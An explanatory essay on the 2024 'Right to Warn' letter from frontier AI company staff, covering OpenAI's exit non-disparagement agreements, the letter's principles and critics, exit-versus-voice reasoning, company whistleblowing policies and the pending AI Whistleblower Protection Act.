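# The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter as an alternative to quitting an AI company over red lines

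## What did the letter ask for, and why in June 2024?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked these and all other frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) to let staff raise concerns about risk, publicly if necessary, without punishment.

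Social scientists use "exit" to mean leaving an organisation over its conduct, and "voice" to mean trying to change that conduct by speaking up, inside the organisation or outside it. Some employees decide in advance on a red line, an act or event they will not accept from their employer. Quitting is the obvious response if the company crosses it. The letter's signatories asked for conditions that would make speaking up another possible response.

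One of the letter's organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI two months earlier, and the terms of his departure explain much of the letter.

### Kokotajlo's resignation and the exit papers

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to TIME's profile *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He told the New York Times that in 2023 he urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. Altman claimed to agree, but Kokotajlo saw little change. He resigned in April 2024. In a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), he explained that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly in trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI systems "generally smarter than humans".

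OpenAI then asked him to sign exit papers that included a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids a person to criticise a company, even using only public information. Kelsey Piper saw the document and reported for the news site Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), that it forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. A forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), quotes the secrecy clause, under which the employee promises to keep the terms confidential "now and forever".

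Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares or similar stakes they had already earned. According to a separation letter in a second Vox report, of 22 May 2024, departing employees with vested units were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. In two cases, however, the termination documents expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for another week to review them, OpenAI pushed back. The company was also offering very little in return for a lifetime of silence, since signing only let employees keep equity they had already earned.

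Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical and would not sign. TIME puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) at nearly $2 million, and Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* at about $1.7 million. The figures may differ because OpenAI's shares had no public market price at the time. In a LessWrong thread started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, and confirmed that he meant giving up $85 for every $15 kept. He did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

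### OpenAI's retreat

Piper's first report came out on 17 May, a few days after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led a safety team with him. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not if people declined to sign the exit documents. People close to the company told Piper this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. On 18 May Altman acknowledged that the documents had included a provision about "potential equity cancellation", apologised for it, and wrote that he had not known about it.

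The second Vox report made that last part hard to accept. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter with the 60-day clause. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

Vox had also found that OpenAI used access to share sales as pressure. When one former employee turned down the first agreement and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his equity and wrote instead that he could not take part in future tender events, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares. Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never clawed back equity was compatible with this threat, because the employee would still have owned his shares even though he could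 not have sold them at those events.

OpenAI then backed down, though its public statement went further than its message to former employees. In the statement, OpenAI said it was "releasing former employees from existing nondisparagement obligations" unless the provision was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had made the same promise to the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes the message, sent on 23 May, as saying that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*, which relays CNBC's account of the memo, reports that the company would also not enforce other non-disparagement terms. A release ends the obligation, but a promise not to enforce it leaves the contract in place, and people who have already seen OpenAI change its policy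 may wonder whether it will do so again.

Which wording people got depended on who they were. Mowshowitz collected several examples:

- William Saunders, who had worked on the same safety team as Leike, read in his email that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement".
- Jeremy Schlatter, an employee in 2017, before OpenAI gave staff equity, received an outright release from non-disparagement. He still kept quiet until the company gave him permission to speak, because he thought he might not be free to mention that the agreement had ever existed.
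- Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR after leaving OpenAI, received a release for one document and a statement of non-enforcement for others. She noted that her original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, so the legal force of an email was unclear.

Piper was nonetheless "quite confident" that OpenAI had widely retracted the contract, after checking with about half a dozen former employees. Kokotajlo also got his equity back, according to Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented him and ten other OpenAI employees for free.

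By June, OpenAI had already conceded much of what the letter would ask for on non-disparagement. This did not change its confidentiality agreements, which forbid people to reveal a company's non-public information. Kokotajlo had signed one when he joined, and it still applied to him. Barnes named these agreements first among the obstacles to safety criticism of AI companies, since they cover anything a person has observed from inside. A non-disparagement clause only makes a difference to criticism based on public information. She also listed the companies' informal powers, such as becoming less willing to collaborate on research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues, which contract reform would not remove.

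### The argument of the letter

The signatories start from risks that AI companies themselves acknowledge, which range from deeper inequality and the spread of false information to autonomous AI systems that escape human control, an outcome that could end in human extinction. The companies hold a lot of non-public information about these risks: what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work, how likely different harms are. They have only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. They also have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that special corporate structures would change this. (OpenAI, a business under the control of a nonprofit, is the obvious example.)

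Without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop these employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which may itself be failing to act.

The signatories said the law mostly could not help employees, because ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks in question are not yet regulated. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an example. OpenAI had published this set of voluntary commitments on testing its models for dangerous abilities, and Hilton thought it thorough. But if commercial pressure left the team too little time to do the tests properly, the company would have broken a public promise and quite possibly no law, and an employee who noticed would have nobody to tell except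 the company. Mowshowitz concluded that safety regulation would be worth having even where it is hard to enforce, because employees could then lawfully report unsafe conduct.

### The four principles

The signatories called on companies to commit voluntarily to four principles. A company could decline all of them, and the letter provides no penalty for one that accepts and later backs out.

**No gag on criticism.** A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid disparagement over risk-related concerns, or retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". The word "hindering" is well chosen because it seems to cover a ban on selling shares as well as their cancellation. But the principle protects only criticism about risk and rules out only financial retaliation, so an employee could keep every vested share and still lose the job.

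The signatories ask each company to set up a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former staff could report concerns to its board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Presumably "verifiably" means that employees could check the anonymity for themselves. The signatories do not name the independent organisation or require anyone who receives a report to investigate or answer it.

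The letter asked companies to support a culture of **open criticism**, in which staff may raise risk-related concerns with the same recipients and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. That condition could greatly limit what staff can disclose. An employee could say in public that safety testing was rushed, but the test results that would prove it might well count as a trade secret.

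The letter asks companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". Once a company has an adequate anonymous channel for raising concerns, the signatories accept that staff should use it first and go public with confidential material only if that fails. Until then, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". In both situations, they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

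This gives a company a reason to build the channel, because doing so narrows what its staff may do. The letter does not specify who decides whether a channel is adequate or how long an employee must wait before concluding that it has failed. Most of the later argument was about this principle.

### Who signed

The letter has thirteen signatories, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Press counts differ. The New York Times report, excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, described a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees, and VentureBeat omitted one person from its list of names.

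Five of the thirteen signatories were current employees, and of those only Nanda signed by name. He said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at Google DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he had worked before. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to earn public trust, and because he wanted to show that the letter was about more than OpenAI. The four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous, which fits the signatories' claim that staff there feared retaliation. But the letter is weak evidence of opinion inside the company because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the signatories were a small share of OpenAI's current and former employees.

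Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Bengio and Hinton shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote a standard AI textbook. None of them worked at a frontier AI company in 2024, so their support added scientific standing but no new inside information. Their endorsement made it harder to dismiss the signatories as a few disgruntled ex-employees with eccentric views about risk. Hinton had faced a similar choice himself, and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

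### Objections and first responses

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought the letter was a serious mistake, although he agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. He objected to the fourth principle because he thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets "at will, based on their own judgement", and that leaks from a frontier AI company could be dangerous however good the motive. He thought a request limited to discussing risk without confidential material would have been enough.

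He was also worried about trust. For years, employees of AI companies had been free to talk publicly about catastrophic risk, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. If safety staff announced that they might disclose it whenever their conscience required, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, leaving safety staff with less influence over launches than before.

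Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought her out for launch discussions because they trusted her to be reasonable, even though they knew her concerns could delay or stop the launch. She added that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its own safety policy. Her reply addresses the worry about meetings better than the worry about leaks, since raising an objection in a meeting is different from publishing confidential documents. On leaks, Saunders and Ziegler argued that the aim was to get companies to create a proper procedure that people would use. Mowshowitz, summarising them, added that OpenAI, at least, would probably not do so unless it faced consequences for failing to.

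"At will" overstates the case for a company with a working channel, because under the letter staff would go there first. For a company without one, Achiam had a point. The hotlines mentioned at the time seem to have been company reporting lines, with no sign that they led to a regulator or an outside body. A company that adopted the fourth principle that June would therefore probably have started under its looser terms, and the company would have controlled how long they lasted.

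Mowshowitz took a position between the two. He thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, but doubted that companies would manage a culture of open criticism. He thought the fourth went too far, because he did not find any promise not to retaliate credible and expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He still considered protection from lawsuits and blacklisting a reasonable minimum, even if a company could still fire people. Beyond that, he preferred an honour system in which a person who believes the danger is grave enough breaks the rule and takes the consequences, "a duty to warn, rather than a right to warn". This would require a sacrifice close to the one Kokotajlo made, and few people with most of their wealth in company shares are likely to volunteer for it.

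The technology newsletter Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) made a different complaint, that the group had offered almost no specifics. Kokotajlo made one concrete allegation in the New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer acknowledged that the signatories would probably say their agreements forbade them to give more detail, but still found it frustrating that people who sign such letters so rarely connect their fears to actual products and decisions.

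Outsiders cannot tell an employee who knows something alarming but cannot say it from one who knows nothing alarming, and Nanda had said outright that he had no warning to give. The letter is therefore poor evidence that any company was hiding a particular danger, but better evidence that the public had no good way to find out whether one was.

In their first responses, the companies committed to very little. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society. OpenAI had also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. A Google spokesman declined to comment. According to the research institute LawAI, the controversy over the exit papers later helped bring about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress.

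## What can quitting do that speaking up cannot, and the reverse?

The terms "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (speaking up) come from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about how declining organisations find out that something is wrong and recover. When customers or members leave, the organisation loses money or people. Speaking up takes more effort, but managers learn what the problem is.

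Hirschman began by asking why the Nigerian railways ran badly for years even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who minded bad service most were the first to switch to lorries, and they would also have complained loudest if they had stayed. Public money covered the lost revenue, so their departure did the managers little harm.

The same thing can happen wherever the people who care most about quality leave first. Those in charge may even welcome the departures. In a passage that the Washington Monthly quotes, Hirschman suggests that the heads of a "lazy monopoly" may want to create some openings for "those whose voice might be uncomfortable" to leave. Frontier AI companies are hardly lazy monopolies, and losing a good researcher to a rival hurts them. But they may be more willing to lose a researcher who mainly delays launches.

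The threat of exit can also strengthen voice. Managers listen more carefully to a critic who could leave and whom they would miss. However, if leaving is very easy, people have less reason to go to the trouble of complaining. Hirschman concluded that voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy. Loyalty helps because it keeps people around long enough to try to change things while they can still threaten to leave. Once they leave, they lose that threat because they have no more labour to withhold.

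William Saunders, who signed the letter, gives an example from OpenAI in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024). The first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework did not specify whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" risk level, meaning that it could endanger humanity as a whole. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release such models unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made the commitment. By the time Saunders wrote about this, he and "many or all" of the others who spoke up had resigned. They had won the commitment by speaking up, but when they quit, OpenAI lost most of the people who were most likely to object if it strayed from that commitment.

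A customer who is unhappy with a railway can solve the problem by no longer using it, but a researcher who leaves an AI company because it might cause a catastrophe is still exposed to the catastrophe. Hirschman discussed cases like this, in which nobody can escape what an organisation produces, and thought the real choice was between speaking up from inside and speaking up from outside after leaving. He also noticed that members can become trapped, because the worse the organisation gets, the more they feel they have to stay to prevent something worse still.

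### Gradual capture and red lines

Hirschman drew this trap partly from *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968). James Thomson had worked on Asian policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, and wanted to explain why officials with doubts about the war had so little effect. Part of his answer was that their colleagues made them feel at home. When George Ball, the under-secretary of state, began to voice doubts, the others encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. Ball could state his objections and the others could feel that they had heard the opposing view, while the escalation continued.

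Hirschman added that a dissenter in this role becomes predictable, so colleagues can discount the dissent in advance. By agreeing to stay on the team, the dissenter also gives up the strongest weapon available, the threat to resign in protest. Ball's colleagues could discount his dissent without silencing him, so a right to warn would not have fixed his problem.

In gradual capture, pay, loyalty and small compromises slowly lead an employee to accept what they would once have refused. At an AI company, shares vest over several years, so there is nearly always another batch to wait for. Household spending can rise to match the salary, and colleagues become friends. People also tend to compare each compromise with the last one instead of with what they believed when they joined. Someone who has accepted a shorter period of safety testing may find it natural to accept a partial test next, and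 then a test that finishes after the launch, without any of these steps looking big enough to resign over.

The employee may be sincere throughout. People also change their minds inside a company for good reasons, since they learn things there that outsiders don't know. It is hard for them to tell whether their views changed because of what they learned or because of the company's influence.

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025) tells anyone at a frontier AI company who hopes to influence it to "Wake up and quit". This seems too strong. Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, helped to improve one of its policies, and still left when he lost trust in its leaders. But people like Saunders are the ones outsiders hear about, and an employee whose standards had slipped would have no reason to write an essay about it.

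A precommitted red line is supposed to help by fixing a trigger and an action early, while the pressure is still weak. An example is "I will resign if the company releases a model that failed its own safety test." The employee then only has to work out whether the event has happened, without deciding again how much it matters. Telling somebody else the exact wording helps, because a person can quietly revise a red line they have kept private.

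Saunders similarly recommends that companies racing to build AGI write down the conditions under which they would stop and plan how they would do it. For individuals, he lists warning signs: leaders keep important information from you, cut you off from power, leave bad decisions uncorrected or don't seriously consider alternatives. If you can't uphold your principles, he thinks the safest default is "to just leave". His warning signs cover much more than a single red line does, but they are easier to explain away, because deciding whether leaders have seriously considered alternatives takes judgement, which capture distorts.

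Red lines have weaknesses of their own. A company that knows where the line is can stop just short of it, or rename what the line forbids. An employee whose line is too strict will be tempted to ignore it rather than give up a lot of money over something minor. If the line is too lax, the employee may act too late to matter. And if an employee lets the company cross one line and promises to act next time, managers will take the next threat less seriously.

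A right to warn would make speaking up easier, but it would not settle when to speak. An employee who may raise a concern at any time can also put it off indefinitely, and one whose standards have drifted may see nothing to report. To avoid putting it off, an employee could commit to a warning in advance, for example by promising to report to a regulator within a week of a particular release. But the employee would still have to choose the trigger and, unlike someone who quits, would remain under the same pressures afterwards.

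The letter's principles also cover former employees, so they would make it easier to quit as well as to speak up. Under the first principle, Kokotajlo could have left OpenAI, kept his vested equity and criticised the company over risk. On Hirschman's account, easier exit strengthens critics' voice inside the company by making their threats to leave more believable, but it also gives them less reason to stay and argue.

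### The case for staying

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, imagines a rushed company that does not take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. Misalignment here means the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. The ten have little political capital, so keeping them has to be easier for the company than firing them. Their safety measures must use few resources and not get in anyone else's way. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people in this position could still reduce the risk substantially, and that every major AI developer should have at least some staff like this.

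If so, a safety researcher's resignation does the most damage at the companies with the fewest safety researchers, which may well be the ones people most want to leave. One commenter who had talked to many people who quit usually advised against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on the person's skills. The commenter made an exception for Anthropic, saying that enough people there would try to put reasonable safety techniques in place that losing one would matter much less.

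Other commenters doubted that the ten would get much done. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought there were "approximately zero useful things" they could do without making other people's work harder, since even finding out what is going on means bothering someone. Shlegeris had imagined the group having 3% of the company's computing power. The same commenter estimated perhaps 0.3%, because ten people are 1% of a thousand researchers and the company would value their work less than other research, but still thought that useful safety work was possible with that amount. According to another reply, a company could shut such people out by restricting the flow of information between teams, not hiring anyone worried about misalignment, or moving the important work to a small trusted group.

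How much the ten could achieve seems to depend heavily on who they are. Commenters on both sides agreed that a carefully chosen group with unusual political skill might achieve something, but two of the sceptics expected much less from ten typical safety researchers. When a company loses its most determined critics, the group that remains will tend to be more typical.

The commenters also argued about whether people who had left AI companies over safety had done so in protest. The one who had talked to many of those people said that most had not directly criticised their old employers, and had left mainly because they found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Another counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when announcing their departure.

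A former OpenAI employee said distrust of the leadership was a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies were not. If the policies had been the reason, the employee said, they would have tried harder to find out what security measures OpenAI had and raised specific objections internally before leaving. Even a principled resignation may therefore give a company nothing specific to fix.

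Employees who stay can collect evidence from inside the company, which is a clear advantage over quitting. But one commenter pointed out that an irresponsible company may stop them from publishing it or block the research altogether. Another suggested combining staying with whistleblowing. A right to warn would help most here, since it would give staff who stay a way to get their evidence out.

### The case for leaving

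A person who quits stops contributing to the company's work. How much this matters depends on who replaces them. If the company finds someone equally good within a month, it loses about a month of work. The effect also depends on the job. A researcher who fears the result of making models more capable can slow that work slightly by leaving, while a safety researcher who leaves may remove a safeguard. Shlegeris's argument is about safety staff, so it gives people who train more powerful models little reason to stay. Some people will also refuse to take part in work they think is wrong, regardless of who replaces them.

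Leaving can also show that a person means what they say, because someone who didn't believe their own warning would be unlikely to give up their job over it. When an employee warns that AI could kill everyone and then goes back to building it, people may conclude that the danger can't be that bad. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, suggests that the public may already be drawing this conclusion because the people who know the technology best keep working on it.

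Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was convincing because he expected it to cost most of his family's wealth. If the company had guaranteed his equity, he could have made the same criticisms with much less to lose, and they would have been weaker evidence of his sincerity. This is a poor argument for keeping the penalty, which probably silences far more people than it makes credible. Even without the penalty, someone who resigns gives up a salary and unvested shares. And giving up money shows only that a person is sincere, not that they are right.

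A resignation also works as a signal only if people hear about it. Saunders planned to leave mostly quietly, to avoid causing problems for people who thought it was worth staying, but changed his mind because of OpenAI's exit agreements. Public resignations can make it easier for those who remain to speak. For example, two Anthropic employees publicly backed some of what Jacob Coxon said when he resigned, according to Fortune (2026).

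Finally, quitting gets a person away from the company's pressure to conform. They no longer depend on it for their salary or have to argue with friends at work about whether a launch is safe. They may face new pressure to agree with colleagues, though, if they join an organisation that campaigns against AI companies.

### An invented example

Suppose an employee named Priya tests models at a frontier AI company. In January she writes down that she will resign if the company releases a model that failed one of its own safety tests. In June a new model fails the test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. Managers change the pass mark, record the result as a "conditional pass" and schedule the launch for 1 July.

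She could quit silently, quit publicly, or warn the board and stay whatever happens. She could also warn the board on 10 June that if the model launches without passing the original test, she will resign on 1 July and say publicly that safety was the reason.

| Option | Withdraws her labour? | Informs outsiders? | Keeps her access? | Resists a shifting line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quit silently | Yes | No | No | Yes, if she acts on the original wording |
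| Quit publicly | Yes | Yes, within the limits of her confidentiality agreement | No | Yes, and others can see where she drew it |
| Warn and stay | No | Only if she also warns someone outside | Yes, unless the company retaliates | No |
| Warn, with a date for quitting | Only if the company ignores her | If she leaves, or warns someone outside | Until the date, at most | Yes, if she keeps to the date |

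If Priya quits silently, the company can replace her with someone who thinks a conditional pass is fine. If she quits publicly, people will learn that a tester resigned over safety, but she may not be free to tell them about the failed test. If she warns and stays, she will be there for the next model and might get this one delayed. But the managers could listen to her and launch anyway. By the next launch, conditional passes may be normal, and Priya may be in George Ball's position, heard but overruled.

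The dated warning seems best in theory. It gives the company a reason to answer and Priya a deadline, and it comes before the release, when there is still something to prevent. But she has to put her name to it, because managers have no reason to fear losing an employee they can't identify, so the anonymous reporting channel the letter asks for doesn't help much with this kind of threat. The company could also dismiss her or cut off her access on 11 June.

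A partial concession is harder to deal with. The managers might offer a second test, run by people they choose. Priya would then have to decide whether that is enough while her job is at stake, which is the sort of decision she wrote down her red line to avoid. She should have said in the warning what would satisfy her. If 1 July comes and she stays anyway, she will probably have less influence than if she had never mentioned a date.

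### Acting together

A company can usually cope with losing Priya, but would find it much harder to lose fifty people like her. Employees traditionally combine their bargaining power through unions, but American labour law makes unions awkward to use in disputes over red lines. Employers have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over business decisions such as whether to release a product. The law also doesn't protect supervisors, which may exclude people who lead research teams. And employers can permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands.

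Staff can also sign open letters together. In "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Signing a letter like this does not deprive the company of their work, as quitting would.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge. Each signatory would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the frontier AI companies also sign. The post doesn't specify K or N. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or work only on safety. They would give their real names and prove where they work, but the organisers would keep the names confidential unless enough people signed. Until then, a website would show only how many had signed at each company, without naming the companies.

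Under the condition, nobody has to stop until enough others do, which addresses the worry that stopping alone achieves nothing. But a single company with too few signatories can block the whole plan. The suggested list has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, where, according to the post, staff would probably face greater government scrutiny and possibly worse consequences than losing their jobs. In the United States, people on some work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if fired. According to the post, there is also probably no way to verify a work email address without some risk that the employer finds out.

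Unlike Priya's red line, the pledge takes effect when enough colleagues sign, regardless of what a company does. A company could therefore release a model that failed its safety test without triggering the pledge. Signatories could probably also withdraw if their circumstances changed, which leaves room for the drift that a precommitment is meant to prevent. The pledge also works only while companies need their researchers. When a commenter raised this, the post's author agreed that the window for researchers to have a major impact "may be closing".

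## What protection do company policies and laws give?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which owns Google DeepMind, all let staff report concerns anonymously and forbid retaliation against those who do. But none has publicly promised not to retaliate against someone who reveals confidential information as a last resort, as the letter asked. American law does not generally protect that person either. A bill in Congress would protect people who warn the government, but not those who warn the press.

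### Company policies

OpenAI has the broadest of the three policies. Its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. One of the policy's examples is failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, so rushed testing of the kind Jacob Hilton described now counts as a safety concern. Employees, contractors and interns can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", or go to a regulator, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI.

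OpenAI's process for safety concerns is weaker than its process for misconduct, though. If someone reports fraud, OpenAI assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews people. If someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that this is a business decision and that the appropriate people are already involved. George Ball's colleagues would easily have passed this check when they overruled him on Vietnam, because the appropriate officials were involved and had heard his objections.

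OpenAI lists "media leaks" as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The outside bodies OpenAI names are all public authorities, whereas the letter also asked for a route to independent experts. This difference became relevant in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom linked the dispute to contact with METR.

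Anthropic goes furthest in protecting criticism. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, commits the company not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Any non-disparagement clause it does use must leave people free to reveal that the clause exists, which OpenAI's exit papers forbade. Staff can also report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on these reports. In March 2026 Anthropic published new reporting rules that let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

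This reporting channel has a narrow purpose. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports staff at frontier AI companies, pointed out that Anthropic's published rules are explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and that unpublished rules cover other misconduct. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the scaling policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, so an employee who thinks they decided wrongly may have no breach to report. Anthropic also has a general forum for safety concerns and an emergency alert system.

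Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law. It may not protect workers who report a dangerous model that violates none of these. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also runs a helpline that takes anonymous reports from employees and contractors.

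| What the letter asked for | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No gag on criticism about risk | Retreated from its lifetime gag in 2024; now bans retaliation, without mentioning equity | No non-disparagement terms that deter public safety concerns | No specific promise |
| Anonymous reports to the board, regulators and independent experts | Anonymous line to the compliance team; staff may also go to authorities | Anonymous reports of policy breaches, with quarterly updates to the board | Anonymous helpline; letters to a board committee about top executives |
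| Open criticism that protects trade secrets | Encourages debate inside the company | Yes, for safety concerns | Staff must not reveal confidential information or appear to speak for Google |
| No retaliation for revealing confidential information as a last resort | Only where the law protects it | No such promise | No such promise |

An employee may not be able to enforce a company's policies in court. AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no legal rights, because American technology companies employ people "at will" and can dismiss them for almost any reason. According to research AIWI cites, over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Most people probably tell a manager first, so this figure doesn't show that telling a manager is riskier than telling a regulator. But a law that protected only reports to the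 government would leave out most of the people who need protection.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It included contractors from the start, as Luskin also found in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, although Sayidali, Ganz and Koch credit a later version with adding them.

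The bill would protect people who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. The second is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Covering such failures would help with the letter's main complaint about existing law, because the danger need not involve anything illegal.

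The law has protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that she had too few officers. In her case, a federal appeals court said in 2010 that whether a danger is substantial and specific depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Chambers later won her job back. By these criteria, a general fear that AI will escape human control would probably be too vague, but a memo showing how a particular model could get out of a particular test environment might well qualify.

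Under this wording, the "violation" is the company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger, so the danger alone doesn't count as one. An employee who goes to a regulator before the company has had a chance to act may have to argue that it was already failing to respond appropriately. A dated, written internal warning would help the employee's case.

The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct amounts to a violation or vulnerability, but doesn't have to be right. This is slightly stricter than a good-faith test, which is how Luskin describes it, because an honest fear with no sensible basis would not count. The employee must also act lawfully, so a company could argue that they obtained or shared documents illegally.

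Grassley's bill protects employees who report to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members or committees of Congress, their supervisors, or colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, independent experts or the general public. Chambers could talk to a newspaper and still win under the law for federal employees, but an OpenAI researcher who did the same would get no protection from the bill.

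If the company retaliates, the employee can complain to the Labor Department under a procedure taken from an aviation whistleblower law. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. If there is no final decision after 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury, unless the employee caused the delay in bad faith.

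The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives the time limit for a claim as at least three years. That limit seems to apply only to the court case. The aviation law allows 90 days for the first complaint to the Labor Department, and the bill does not appear to change this, so someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might miss the deadline.

An employee who wins would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. For someone who earned $400,000 a year and spent a year out of work, double back pay would be $800,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. No contract could waive these rights, and a company could not force employees into private arbitration before they sought help from the Labor Department or a court.

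### Where the bill stands

By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as Senate amendment 6115 to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) says the two chambers were already working to reconcile their versions that month. Congress was still negotiating in early December, and it was unclear whether the amendment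 would survive. If the amendment is dropped and Congress doesn't pass the original bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

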